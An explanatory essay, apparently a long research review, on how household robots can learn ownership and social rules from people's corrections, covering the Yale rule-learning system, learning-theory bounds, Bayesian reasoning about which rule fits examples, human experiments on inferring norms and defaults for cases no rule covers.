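A robot that relied on a model could therefore take a side in a dispute it had not detected, or settle on a compromise that few people support. In a scenario about a shared tent, one group of people gave the original buyer about half the points and another gave the buyer all of them. The models' answers clustered around 70. This number is a share of ownership, not a 70% probability that the buyer is the sole owner, so putting it straight into the Yale system's list would be a mistake.

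Models also responded differently from people when details of the scenario changed. When the material changed from grass to gold, people gave the maker of the object 43 fewer points on average, while models gave 21 fewer. When other people recognised a later holder as the owner, models gave that holder 16 more points, but people gave about four fewer. Several details changed between these scenarios, so the differences can't be attributed to the gold or the recognition alone.

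These cases were chosen to be difficult, and few people would disagree about who owns Casey's mug. The participants also all came from one country, and Xiao and colleagues did not test whether a model's stated judgment would guide what it did with an object. But homes do contain things like the piano, and a robot that has learned never to move other people's belongings still needs to know whose permission to get before moving it. If both partners have a serious claim, getting permission from both would be safer than relying on a model's estimate of who owns more of it.

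## How accurate the learned rules were, and how many corrections a rule needs

Tan and colleagues measured their system's rule learning in a simulated workspace with 20 coloured blocks and three people, whom they call agents. Each agent owned five blocks, and the other five had no owner. The system had to discover three hidden rules:

- don't throw away anything that belongs to somebody;
- don't pick up anything that belongs to agent 2;
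- don't collect anything red.

The researchers gave the system permissions for some of the blocks, had it learn rules from them, and compared the rules' predictions with the right answers. In one version the system had full information about who owned each block, while in another it had only 40% to 80% confidence about ownership. The results are averages over the three actions and 100 runs.

| Permissions given for | Accuracy, owners known | F1, owners known | Accuracy, owners uncertain | F1, owners uncertain |
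|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 20 blocks | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.889 | 0.840 |
| half the blocks | 0.945 | 0.875 | 0.842 | 0.724 |
| a quarter of the blocks | 0.787 | 0.523 | 0.761 | 0.519 |

The paper's text gives the middle level as 75% of the blocks, but its table gives 50%. The table is probably right, because the discussion of the results also mentions 50%. Tan and colleagues left the mismatch in the version they published in 2019.

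### What the scores mean

Accuracy is the share of blocks for which the rules give the right answer. It overstates how much the system has learned here, because a robot that has learned nothing can still be right quite often. If it allows everything, it is correct for about 5 of the 20 blocks when throwing things away and about 15 of the 20 for each of the other two actions, for an average accuracy of 0.583.

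F1 is harder to earn by allowing everything, because it depends on finding the forbidden blocks:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of refused blocks that are off limits, and recall is the share of off-limits blocks that the robot refuses. Suppose the robot refuses four blocks, and three of them are among agent 2's five off-limits blocks. It is right about 17 of the 20 blocks, so its accuracy is 0.85. Its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.6, which gives an F1 of only 0.67. A robot that allows everything refuses none of the off-limits blocks, so its F1 is 0.

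But F1 overstates how well a robot performs when it forbids too much. The paper reports only the first row below, and the others follow from the same set-up.

| Strategy | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| allow everything | 0.583 | 0 |
| forbid everything | 0.417 | about 0.55 |
| give the commoner answer for each action | 0.75 | about 0.29 |

With permissions for only five blocks, the learned rules were barely more accurate than the last strategy, and their F1 was slightly worse than forbidding everything. Unlucky samples probably explain much of this. If the researchers picked the five blocks at random, about one run in five included none of agent 2's blocks, so the system had no example of the rule about picking up. Roughly another one in five included no ownerless block, so the system had no example of something it could throw away.

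The 0.995 in the top row measures how well the rules fitted known examples, not how well they predicted new ones, because the system already had the answers for all 20 blocks. If the lower rows also cover all 20 blocks, and the rules fitted every example given, accuracy on the remaining blocks was about 89% with ten examples and 72% with five.

### Learning on the job

In a second test, the system had to collect or throw away all 20 blocks while it learned the same rules, starting with no knowledge of the rules or the owners. Tan and colleagues compared its mistakes with those of a robot that allows everything. The last column adds a comparison with a robot that refuses everything.

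| Task | Yale system | Allow everything | Refuse everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| collect the blocks | 6.30 | 8.75 | 11.25 |
| throw the blocks away | 6.32 | 15 | 5 |

The system clearly beat both alternatives at collecting. When throwing things away, it made far fewer mistakes than the permissive robot. The robot that refuses everything made fewer still, because 15 of the 20 blocks were off limits. A robot that never throws anything away is useless for this task. But the count gives equal weight to keeping an ownerless block and destroying someone's property, and most households would consider the second worse.

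By the end of a run, the learned rules had an accuracy of 0.975 and an F1 of 0.937 for collecting, and 0.877 and 0.812 for throwing away. These scores are good for about six corrections, but the system also stored its 14 or so uncorrected predictions as examples, so it learned from 20 correctly labelled blocks. When ownership mattered, the teacher also supplied the true owner with each correction, much like saying "Don't, that's Casey's!"

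### Three scenes on a real robot

The video of the Baxter robot shows that the system can run on a physical machine, but Tan and colleagues don't report the number of attempts or failures, so we can't tell how reliably it runs.

Science News' *This robot learned not to mess with other people's stuff* reports that Tan had handled only the red blocks, so the robot inferred that they all belonged to one person. The article identifies the user who later asked the robot to throw one away as Tan's co-author Jake Brawer. The robot replied that this was forbidden "if it is owned by Xuan", meaning Tan.

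None of the three scenes required the robot to handle the two hardest parts of the problem together, which are guessing who owns an object and working out a rule from examples. With the red blocks, the robot had to guess the owner but treated Tan's reprimand as a stated rule. When it worked out a rule from three prohibitions and one permission, it already knew the owners.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

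Tan and colleagues also read the rules the system induced in simulation. When ownership was certain and the system had permission data for at least half the blocks, its rules were generally close in meaning to the hidden ones. With less permission data or uncertain ownership, the rules tended to differ considerably in meaning, though they still predicted more than 76% of permissions correctly. The researchers expected this because many different rules fit a small set of examples.

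A wrong rule could easily score well in the simulation, because each agent's blocks lay close together and the system has a predicate for the area an object is in. For example, "don't pick up things in the left corner" could predict almost as well as "don't pick up agent 2's things". The scores can't be used to tell the two rules apart, because the blocks stayed where they were. If agent 2 moved a block across the table, the corner rule would no longer protect it, but would protect anything someone else put in its place.

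The Baxter scenes happen to include a change of this kind. While all the red blocks were Tan's, a rule about red things and a rule about Tan's things would have produced the same behaviour. Then Brawer claimed a red block and the robot threw it away, which fits the rule about Tan's things but not the one about red things.

Zhang and colleagues make the same point with their glass of water. When someone later moves the laptop beside it to the middle of the table, the glass's original spot becomes acceptable if the person was worried about the laptop, but not if they were worried about the edge.

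A fairer test of a learned rule changes the surroundings between corrections. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (Lee, Dennler and colleagues, 2026) did this with a simulated arm that had to carry coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball past other objects. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds the laptop to the things the robot considers, broadens it to all electronics, and drops irrelevant things such as a nearby bowl. The robot then learns from demonstrations how much each remaining thing matters.

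The researchers changed the objects on the table after each of five corrections. Their system performed well after one or two corrections and kept doing so. A rival method that could only add features got worse as corrections accumulated, partly because it kept irrelevant features. However, the new system relies on the language model's common sense, which Lee and colleagues say breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences, and a household's rule about one particular pencil is likely to be both.

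### How many examples guarantee a good rule

Learning theory gives a standard answer to how many examples a learner needs before it can trust any rule that fits them all. Let H be the number of candidate rules, ε the share of wrong answers we can tolerate, and δ the chance we accept of ending up with a worse rule than that. The number of examples, m, should be at least

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln H + ln(1/δ))

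where ln is the natural logarithm. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives the proof, which is short:

1. Call a rule bad if it is wrong more than a share ε of the time. It fits one random example with a probability of at most 1 − ε.
2. It fits m independent examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m.
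3. There are at most H bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most H(1 − ε)^m.
4. Once m reaches the value in the formula, this chance is no more than δ.

If the robot has eight yes-or-no predicates and a rule can include or omit each one, there are 2⁸ = 256 candidate rules. The table uses δ = 0.05.

| Predicates | Candidate rules | Examples for at most 10% error | Examples for at most 25% error |
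|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 58 | 24 |
| 8 | 256 | 86 | 35 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 141 | 57 |

Adding predicates requires fairly few extra examples, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible rules, but letting rules take any form requires far more. In the textbook's example with 30 predicates, a robot needs 752 examples to have a 99% chance of learning a rule with at most 5% error if rules can only join conditions with "and". If a rule can be any pattern of forbidden and allowed cases, it needs almost 15 billion.

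### Why fewer examples can be enough

People are unlikely to correct a robot 86 times about mugs. With 256 candidate rules, the formula requires 35 examples even to keep the error below 25%. Yet the Yale rules were wrong about only 5.5% of blocks when the system had examples for half of them.

These results are consistent because the formula gives a number of examples that is always enough, whatever the true rule is and whatever mix of objects the robot meets, rather than the number a particular case needs. Montana State University's *Computational Learning Theory* warns that this number may be a substantial overestimate. Many bad rules are wrong far more than 10% of the time, so a few examples eliminate them. The guarantee also covers a learner that picks the worst rule that fits the examples, and a learner with sensible expectations about which rules are likely can do better. Each of the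 hidden Yale rules also had only one condition.

The formula also assumes that examples are random. A learner that can choose what to ask about needs far fewer examples. As VUB's *Computational Learning Theory* explains, a perfect question eliminates half the remaining candidates, so eight questions are enough to find the right one among 256 rules.

A helpful teacher can do better still. Goldman and Kearns, in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, study how few examples a teacher needs to single out any rule in a given set. For rules that join conditions with "and", *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives their answer as two more than the number of conditions in the rule, or one more than the total number of predicates if that is smaller. A rule with one condition therefore takes at most three examples. To teach "don't pick up Casey's things", a person could:

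1. forbid Casey's red mug in the kitchen;
2. forbid Casey's blue scarf in the hall, which rules out the colour, the room and the type of object;
3. allow Blake's pen, which rules out a ban on everything and a ban on everybody's things.

People who correct a robot during housework react to whatever it has just picked up, rather than choosing examples this carefully. If it picks up Casey's mug and then Casey's bowl, both from the kitchen, the robot still can't tell whether the kitchen matters, and more corrections of the same kind won't help. The textbook notes that an adversary could defeat a learner by choosing examples that never separate the right rule from the wrong ones. The same thing can happen by accident in a household where Casey's things all stay in the kitchen.

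The guarantee itself holds only if future cases come from the same mix as the examples. It lapses when Casey moves to another room, which is just when a wrong rule about location would start to cause trouble. It also requires correct labels and a candidate list that includes the right rule. If the robot lacks the necessary predicate, University of Illinois' *PAC Learning* (2025) gives a different formula:

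m ≥ (1/(2ε²))(ln H + ln(2/δ))

With 256 candidate rules and the same δ, this gives 462 examples for an ε of 10% and 74 for 25%. That many examples guarantee only that a rule's error rate on them is within ε of its true error rate, so even the best candidate may have a high error rate.

### Conditions the tests left out

The Yale simulations were easier than a home in several ways. The system had a predicate for every hidden rule, and none of the rules had exceptions. The teacher was a program that never contradicted itself. On Baxter, two of the researchers gave the corrections. Tan and colleagues therefore did not test untrained users, people who disagree about what the robot may do, or a vocabulary that lacks the right predicate. They also did not test the system in a real home, which has many more kinds of object. Matthias Scheutz, a robotics researcher at Tufts University who was not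 involved, told Science News that it was "an open question" how far the system would scale up to more realistic settings.

In a later study, Zhang and colleagues gave a simulated robot requirements that its set of rules could not express. The robot gained a point for an acceptable action, lost one for an unacceptable action and scored nothing for holding off. In new situations it averaged 0.263 points per job, about 55% of the 0.478 it would have earned with perfect knowledge of the requirement, even with a second learner to pick up patterns outside its rules. On requirements of the kinds its rules were designed for, it averaged 0.573 out of a possible 0.861, or about 67%, although the researchers had removed the matching kind of rule each time.

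Errors in perception also lowered scores. In the same study, a version of the system without memory scored 0.551 on the kinds of requirement the rules were designed for when it relied on its cameras, and 0.682 when the researchers gave it the true facts about each scene. The Yale simulation made the ownership of the blocks uncertain, but not their colour or position.

Lee and colleagues tested their system with 12 people, five of whom had little or no experience of robots. The participants typed corrections while watching a simulated robot arm, and they rated the system significantly better than two rival methods at understanding what they meant. But the researchers chose in advance what each person should teach and showed them the path the robot should take, so participants didn't have to notice when the robot broke one of their own rules. Nor was anyone else teaching the same robot something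 different.

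## Choosing among rules that fit the same corrections

Suppose a household robot has 20 objects to tidy. Five are Casey's, ten belong to other people and five belong to nobody. Someone stops it from picking up Casey's mug, then Casey's plate, then Casey's scarf. "Don't pick up Casey's things" fits all three corrections, and so does "don't pick up anyone's things". The difficulty is a general one:

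1. A few corrections fit many different rules.
2. When several rules fit every correction, the corrections alone cannot show which rule is right.
3. A robot that settles on one of these rules must therefore rely on something else.

Philosophers call this underdetermination. The "something else" may be an accident of programming, such as the order in which the software lists the candidate rules. A robot can do better by using a prior, which is how probable each rule was before the corrections, or an assumption about how the corrections came about. Bayes' rule allows for both. It multiplies each rule's prior by its likelihood, which is how probable these corrections were if the rule is right. The rule with the larger product is more probable. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, observe that most models of learning leave out how examples reach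 the learner. Depending on how the corrections came about, two rules can both fit them and still make them unequally probable, so the second premise above does not always hold.

### Why the smaller rule can be the better guess

*Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) explains the idea with dice. A friend picks a die at random from a set of dice with six to ten sides and rolls it 12 times out of sight. Every roll is below 6. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but a six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to produce them as a ten-sided one.

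The same reasoning applies to the mug, plate and scarf if somebody drew them at random from the things the rule forbids. For a rule that covers a given number of objects, its size, the likelihood of n examples is:

P(n examples, if the rule is right) = (1/size)^n

If the rule covers only Casey's five things, the likelihood of the three examples is 1/125. If it covers all 15 owned things, the likelihood is 1/3,375. The examples therefore favour the narrow rule by 27 to 1, which makes it 96% probable if the two rules started out level. One example would have favoured it by only 3 to 1. (The formula lets the same object come up twice. If every example has to be a new object, the factor for three examples is 45.5.)

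Psychologists call this the size principle. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) used it to explain how children learn words from a few examples. If "fep" meant any dog, it would be a strange coincidence for a child to hear it several times, always for a Dalmatian.

On its own, the size principle favours rules that are too narrow. A rule that forbids only the mug, the plate and the scarf has a size of three, so it beats the rule about Casey's things by nearly 5 to 1. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites Xu and Tenenbaum's own warning that if every possible rule starts out equally probable, the winning rule never covers anything beyond the examples. The learner therefore needs a prior that favours the kinds of rule people actually have.

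### Who chose the examples

During housework, though, people object to whatever the robot happens to pick up. If it picks objects at random, the chance that its first three are all Casey's is about the same under either rule. Once it has picked them up, someone is certain to stop it under either rule, so the likelihoods are equal and the factor of 27 falls to 1. All three objects may have been Casey's by coincidence, or because the robot started in Casey's room.

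Shafto and colleagues distinguish weak sampling, in which something unrelated to the rule selects the object and the rule only determines its label, from strong sampling, in which objects are drawn at random from the cases that fit the rule. The experiments in *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning* created weak sampling by giving people feedback on their own guesses, which is close to a robot picking something up and somebody objecting.

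A robot that chooses its own objects can also learn from not being corrected. If it also picked up Blake's pen in front of someone reliable who said nothing, that would count against the broad rule. If it has been stopped three times and has seen no such case, it can only use its prior to choose between the rules.

Someone deliberately teaching the robot would choose examples in yet another way. Shafto and colleagues model a teacher who chooses the examples that will most help the learner reach the right rule, and a learner who knows the teacher is doing so. If everybody's things were off limits, a good teacher would probably include something of Blake's, because three of Casey's things would also fit the narrow rule that only Casey's things are off limits.

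In a simple version of this model, the teacher chooses each set of three examples with a probability proportional to how confident that set would make a naive learner in the right rule. Three of Casey's things would make the learner 50% confident in the broad rule, while any set that includes someone else's would make the learner certain of it. A teacher of the broad rule is therefore half as likely to choose a particular set of three of Casey's things as a particular set that includes something of Blake's.

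| How the three examples came about | Odds for "Casey's" over "anyone's" | Probability of "Casey's", from even priors |
|---|---|---|
| the robot picked them up and someone stopped it | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| someone drew them at random from the forbidden things | 27 to 1 | 96% |
| someone chose them to teach the rule | 53 to 1 | 98% |

If the teacher also allows for the learner's reasoning, the last odds rise to about 1,400 to 1. That seems far too confident for a real household, where people teach less carefully. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied people who taught text patterns by giving strings that did or did not match. Their helpful examples came in clusters and depended on one another, so it is wrong to multiply probabilities for real lessons as if each example were drawn independently. The paper also showed one way to add reasoning about the teacher to an existing learning algorithm.

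The three assumptions lead a robot to treat Blake's pen very differently. A robot that mistakes ordinary interruptions for lessons will be nearly certain, without any evidence, that the pen is allowed. A robot usually knows whether it chose an object itself or a person pointed it out. The Yale records do not include this information, but a robot could easily store it with each `forbid` and apply the size principle only to examples that a person selected.

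### Whether people make the same distinction

Xu and Tenenbaum tested this in a separate 2007 study. Participants learned a new word from three similar objects. In one version a teacher picked all three, and in the other the learner picked two of them and was told that they were right. Both groups had the same kind of evidence, but those with a teacher gave the word a narrower meaning. Among adults, the difference between the groups was very large, at about 1.5 standard deviations, but only 14 adults took part.

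Lewis and Frank (2016), in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated the study five times. Their first attempt, which analysed data from 195 adults, found a difference of only 0.17 standard deviations, which could easily have been chance. Across all five attempts, people did generalise more narrowly from a teacher's examples, but the effect was smaller than in the original. Lewis and Frank also mention a finding by Spencer, Perone and colleagues that several similar examples narrowed people's interpretation of a word when the examples appeared together, but not when they appeared one after another. Household corrections arrive one at a time, perhaps days apart. A robot need not share this weakness, since it can keep a record of every correction, but the person correcting it may not expect it to draw such fine inferences from three scattered remarks.

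Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019), in *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, told 184 people that certain animals shared an invented property, and asked how likely it was that a whole class of animals had it. Half read that somebody had chosen the examples to illustrate the variety of living things with the property. The others read that a student had found the examples by opening a book at random pages. On a scale from 1 to 7, ratings averaged 4.33 with chosen examples and 5.23 with random ones. The difference was largest when the examples were alike, such as rabbits, raccoons and squirrels.

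The "chosen" instructions describe a helpful teacher rather than random draws from the right category, so the experiment does not isolate the size principle. It does support the broader claim that people read the same examples differently depending on where they came from. In Hayes and colleagues' analysis, dogs and wolves could stand for canines or for all mammals, but dogs and koalas fit only "mammals" among the categories considered, regardless of how they were chosen. A correction about Blake's pen would likewise rule out "Casey's things".

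### Expectations about what rules are like

Research on norms has mostly used the size principle to explain why people read rules narrowly. For example, a rule may cover only what a person does, or also what a person allows. Suppose someone scolds a robot for dropping crumbs on the counter. The rule might forbid it only to drop crumbs, or also to leave other people's crumbs there. The broader rule covers every case the narrower one does and more, so the size principle favors the narrower one. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that children could arrive at the narrow reading this way from scant and ambiguous evidence. May adds that, in recorded conversations, adults mostly tell children what the children themselves should or shouldn't do.

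In the 2016 experiments, people inferred the narrow rule from a single violation. But under the size principle, one example is weak evidence for that rule. If the broad rule covers twice as many cases, the odds are only 2 to 1, so people presumably already expected a narrow rule.

Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people learn this expectation. Most of the rules people encounter forbid doing something, so they expect a new rule to do the same. Such a belief about what rules are generally like is called an overhypothesis. Ayars and Nichols tested the idea by teaching people either three rules against allowing an outcome or three rules against producing one. People in the first group were more likely to think that a new rule also forbade allowing the outcome. The effect was stronger after three such rules than after one. In a final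 study, people who had read about laws that punish even accidents were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents too.

This gives a robot a prior that nobody has to invent. Suppose it has already learned six rules about belongings in a household, and five of them protect everyone's things. It might then start with odds of 5 to 1 for "anyone's things" over "Casey's things". If the robot chose the mug, plate and scarf itself, the odds stay at 5 to 1, and it should leave Blake's pen alone. If somebody drew them at random from the forbidden things, the factor of 27 in favor of "Casey's things" outweighs the prior, and that rule leads by 5.4 to 1. But a robot has no earlier rules to guide its first ones, and a mistake in those would bias how it interprets everything that followed.

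### Whom a rule binds

Partington and colleagues studied rules that are narrow in a different way, because they apply only to some people. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants. In most versions, the inhabitants were two groups of creatures, Hibbles and Glerks, and about a third of each group wore, for example, a ribbon. Participants watched a video in which four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, were each described as breaking a rule. They then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from outside that group was breaking it too.

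The researchers varied the group's share of the population. If the rule applied to everyone, four violations from a small group would be a bigger coincidence than four from a large one, so by the size principle they should be stronger evidence that the rule binds only that group. The last column below gives the prior odds, in favour of a rule for everyone, that a Bayesian learner would need to match the adults' answers.

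| Group's share of the island | Judged the rule to apply outside it | Prediction from even priors | Prior odds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | under 1% | about 240 to 1 |
| 50% | 39% | 6% | about 10 to 1 |
| 80% | 48% | 29% | about 2 to 1 |
| 100% | 70% | 50% | about 2 to 1 |

The adults' answers moved in the predicted direction, which is decent evidence that people are sensitive to group size. Partington and colleagues also conclude that people lean towards rules that bind everyone. However, no single prior produces all four answers, because the one that fits the bottom rows is about a hundred times too weak for the top row. Some participants may have paid little attention to group size, which would be correct if they thought the violations in the video were chosen in some unrelated way. A percentage of judgments is also not the same as one person's degree of belief.

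The researchers gave 120 children the 20% and 80% versions. Seven- and eight-year-olds extended the rule to everyone in 24% of usable answers when the group was small and 55% when it was large. Five- and six-year-olds did so about equally often, in 62% and 58% of answers. The younger children's descriptions of the rule varied somewhat with group size, but their judgments did not.

This matters when a visiting child asks a robot whether it's all right to touch Casey's things. The corrections the robot has received are no evidence about whether the rule applies to visitors, because people would have addressed them to a robot either way. If the robot applied the size principle without accounting for this, it would take the pattern as evidence that the rule applies only to robots.

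### Seeing a norm where there may be none

The robot also needs a prior probability that a norm exists at all. Young children seem to start with a high one. *The emergence of human prosociality* describes experiments that test whether a child objects when a puppet breaks a rule, even though the child has nothing to lose by it. According to *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, children as young as three object to someone using an object the "wrong" way after seeing an adult use it the "right" way just once. One demonstration could reflect a norm, a habit or a whim, so the children must be assuming that it reflects a norm.

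Adults do something similar when they hear "Don't" without a reason. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025) told people that an action was unsafe for a fictional group called Glerks, for example because purple berries were poisonous to them. Participants wrote what a Glerk parent would tell a child. Other people read only those summaries and wrote their own, and so on for four generations. The reasons gradually disappeared, leaving instructions such as "Don't eat the purple berries". On a six-point scale, agreement that the action was forbidden rose from 3.48 among people who had read only the original text to 4.32 in the fourth generation, and agreement that Glerks are punished for it rose from 3.21 to 3.82.

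A robot could make the same mistake when Blake passes on a warning from Casey. Casey says, "Don't pick up that mug, it's full of hot tea", but Blake tells the robot only, "Don't pick up that mug". The robot then looks for a norm that explains the warning. If it knows the mug is Casey's, a norm against picking up other people's belongings will seem a good candidate.

### Whether this kind of learning can explain complex rules

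Nichols's *Rational rules* combines several of these ideas to explain how people could acquire moral rules by general-purpose statistical learning. John Mikhail, who thinks that people are born with much of their moral grammar, has three objections. First, Nichols's learner starts out with concepts such as agent, intention, cause and wrong, and with a set of candidate rules, and the theory explains none of these. Second, the theory shows only that children could learn this way, whereas people on Mikhail's side usually argue that such learning is unlikely, not impossible. Third, the rules in the experiments are too simple. Ordinary children come to understand self-defence, honest mistakes, negligence and a duty to rescue, and many such rules require comparing an act with its alternatives.

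Nichols concedes the point about concepts. Ayars and Nichols's experiments partly answer the claim that the preference for rules about doing is innate. A few examples of other rules can shift that preference, although an innate preference could be flexible too. The point about complexity also has a partial answer. May explains that the harm people intend is a subset of the harm they foresee, so the size principle could lead a learner to a rule against intended harm only. Such a rule is a central part of the principle of double effect, one of Mikhail's own examples. But this answer doesn't explain how a child learns when self-defence excuses a blow. May also points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as leaving debts unpaid or dishes unwashed, and a full theory has to explain the broader rules that cover them.

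The first two objections matter less for robots, because designers can supply the concepts and robots don't have to learn the way children do. The objection about complexity still applies. If tea is spreading across the table towards Casey's laptop, the robot should probably move the laptop despite the rule against touching it. No prior over the Yale system's rules would help, because none of those rules can express the exception "unless leaving it there would be worse".

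### Updating beliefs about 68 norms at once

Oldenburg and Tan tested how well a simulated agent that starts with an explicit prior over norms learns by watching others. The agents gather apples beside a river that gets dirtier over time. Three experienced agents follow five norms, including staying away from apples in other agents' territory and, for an agent in the cleaner's role, cleaning the river when it is more than 30% dirty. A newcomer starts with 68 candidate norms, each given a low probability, and watches the others for 300 steps without being corrected.

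The newcomer works out what each agent would do if it only wanted to get apples with little effort. If an agent passes up apples in someone else's territory, the norm against taking them becomes more probable. The newcomer assumes that all three agents know and follow the same norms, so it pools the evidence from them. It counts a norm as learned once the norm's probability reaches 95%. The table shows average results over 13 runs with all five norms in force.

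| Steps watched | Recall (share of the real norms learned) | Precision (share of the learned norms that were real) |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 |

By the end, the newcomer had learned roughly four of the five norms, along with about nine that nobody was following. It still learned much faster than methods that pick up habits by trial and error, without explicit rules, which need millions of steps. But a household robot that followed nine nonexistent prohibitions would be a nuisance, and longer observation lowered precision.

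Oldenburg and Tan identify two causes. One is that agents can avoid something for reasons unrelated to norms. Regular cleaning kept the river from getting more than 55% dirty, so the newcomer never saw anybody move in those conditions and often concluded that moving was forbidden in them. A household robot that watches a family through the summer might similarly decide that using the fireplace is forbidden.

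The other cause is a shortcut in the calculation. With 68 candidates there are 2⁶⁸ possible combinations of norms, far too many to check, so the newcomer updates its belief in each norm as if that norm were the only one. This gives wrong answers when norms overlap, as when one applies above 30% dirt and another above 40%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two overlapping norms each start at 5%, and that the observed behaviour is 400 times as likely if at least one of them holds as if neither does. Calculating the probabilities jointly gives a 98% chance that at least one holds but only about a 50% chance for each, because either would be enough to explain the behaviour. The shortcut instead raises each norm to 95.5%, so the newcomer adopts both.

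The newcomer also missed some real norms. Even after 300 steps, it gave an average probability of only 0.4 to the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, and the newcomer treated these failures as evidence that there was no duty. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that a better learner would distinguish failing to fulfill a duty from not having one.

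Corrections would help with some of this. An objection to the farmer's late payment would be strong evidence of the duty. But the imaginary prohibitions would probably remain, like the Yale robot's overly broad bans, because people seldom notice when a robot holds back. Seeing someone do a supposedly forbidden thing without getting into trouble would be better evidence against those prohibitions.

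Oldenburg and Tan also ran the simulation with three learners and no experienced agents. The learners tried out possible norms, took one another's behaviour as evidence, and converged on a shared set of norms, many of which served no purpose. Two household robots that learned from each other could likewise adopt a pointless rule, such as never entering the pantry.

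## Cases nobody has mentioned: allow, refuse or ask

Suppose a household has taught its robot not to pick up Casey's things and not to touch hot pans. A parcel with no name on it turns up on the stairs. Neither rule covers the parcel, but the robot still has to move it or leave it there.

There are two closure principles, or defaults for such cases:

- natural liberty: whatever is not explicitly forbidden is permitted;
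- residual prohibition: whatever is not explicitly permitted is forbidden.

Deontic logic defines "permitted" as "not forbidden". A robot that hasn't been told about a ban on moving parcels still can't conclude that moving them is permitted, because there may be a ban that nobody has mentioned.

Every norm learner ends up with a closure principle, even if its designers never chose one, because the robot either moves the parcel or doesn't. It can mix the two principles, allowing unmentioned actions in the kitchen (liberty) and refusing them in the bedrooms (prohibition). It can also ask, but then it needs a default for when nobody answers. In *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, Gaus and Nichols (2017) compare this choice with the old puzzle of a hungry donkey between two piles of hay. The donkey can pick either pile, since both are better than starving, but someone who wants to follow the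 rules can't pick at random, because one of the options may break them.

Tan and colleagues chose natural liberty, so the Yale robot would move the parcel. Gaus and Nichols describe a cricket match that shows how this principle can go wrong. In 1981, New Zealand needed six runs from the last ball to tie with Australia. The Australian captain told the bowler to roll the ball along the ground, which made it impossible to hit for six. No written rule forbade this, but the tactic caused an uproar that eventually involved the Australian prime minister.

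### How people fill the gap

People use both principles, depending on how they learned the rules. In *Unspoken Rules*, Nichols and Gaus (2018) found that people taught only prohibitions inferred that other actions were allowed, while people taught only permissions inferred that other actions were forbidden. People taught one rule of each kind tended to infer that a new action was allowed, but less so when it could do harm.

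In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) repeated the main test with 80 adults. They described a farm with four barns and a rule book for mice that "has only two rules". Half the participants read that mice must not visit the red barn or the yellow barn, and the other half read that mice are allowed to visit those two. Everyone rated whether a mouse could visit the green barn, from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible). The average rating was 5.74 after the prohibitions and 1.93 after the permissions.

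People may be less consistent in inferring a general ban from permissions than in inferring general liberty from prohibitions. In two of Gaus and Nichols's earlier experiments, with 114 and 49 people, those taught prohibitions clearly tended to assume that actions not covered by the rules were allowed, but the answers of those taught permissions did not differ significantly from chance.

Stegall and colleagues also told 40 adults that mice must visit the red barn and the yellow barn. These adults leaned slightly towards thinking that Marky could visit the green barn too, but they clearly did not think Marky had to. No version of the rules led adults to infer a new duty. If someone tells a robot that it must water the fern and the ficus, most adults would probably not expect it to conclude that it must also water the cactus.

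The researchers then tested 103 children aged four to six, using simpler wording.

| What the children heard about two barns | Most common answer about the green barn | Children who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| it's not okay to go in | okay | 25 of 35 |
| it's okay to go in | not okay | 23 of 34 |
| mice have to go in | not okay | 23 of 33 |

The first two rows match the adult pattern, although the second result fell just short of statistical significance. In the last row, children drew the opposite conclusion from adults, perhaps because young children tend to apply norms strictly. Among children who heard prohibitions, the older ones were more likely to infer that unmentioned actions were allowed. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), apparently the completed version of this study, covers 120 children and reports that those taught prohibitions judged new actions restrictively until age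 five.

### Why corrections are different from a rule book

A household robot mostly hears prohibitions, so if it copied the adults, it would conclude that anything not prohibited is allowed. But the adults had a good reason to conclude this, which the robot lacks. An older mouse taught the rules, and the book had only two. One of Gaus and Nichols's participants explained that if the green barn were off limits, "there would be a rule specifying that". This reasoning makes sense when a knowledgeable teacher has chosen the rules to be informative. People correct a robot only where it has made a mistake, so if it has never touched a parcel, nobody has had a reason to mention parcels.

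Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let f be the chance that moving the parcel is forbidden, before the robot considers what people have told it. Let m be the chance that it would have heard about such a ban by now if there were one. After hearing nothing, the robot should believe that:

P(forbidden) = f(1 − m) / (f(1 − m) + 1 − f)

With invented numbers and f set to 25%:

| How the robot learned its prohibitions | m | Chance that moving the parcel is forbidden |
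|---|---|---|
| someone carefully listed everything off limits | 0.95 | 1.6% |
| someone gave a quick tour and said what came to mind | 0.5 | 14% |
| people objected to mistakes, none involving parcels | 0 | 25% |

Natural liberty is a good approximation in the first row. In the last row, the lack of a ban is no evidence at all.

The Yale system also misses the opposite inference. Suppose Casey shows the robot around and says, "You can pick up anything in the kitchen and the hall." Most people would understand that the bedrooms are off limits. But the system uses permissions only to narrow existing bans, so the robot would still pick things up in the bedrooms unless a ban already applied there.

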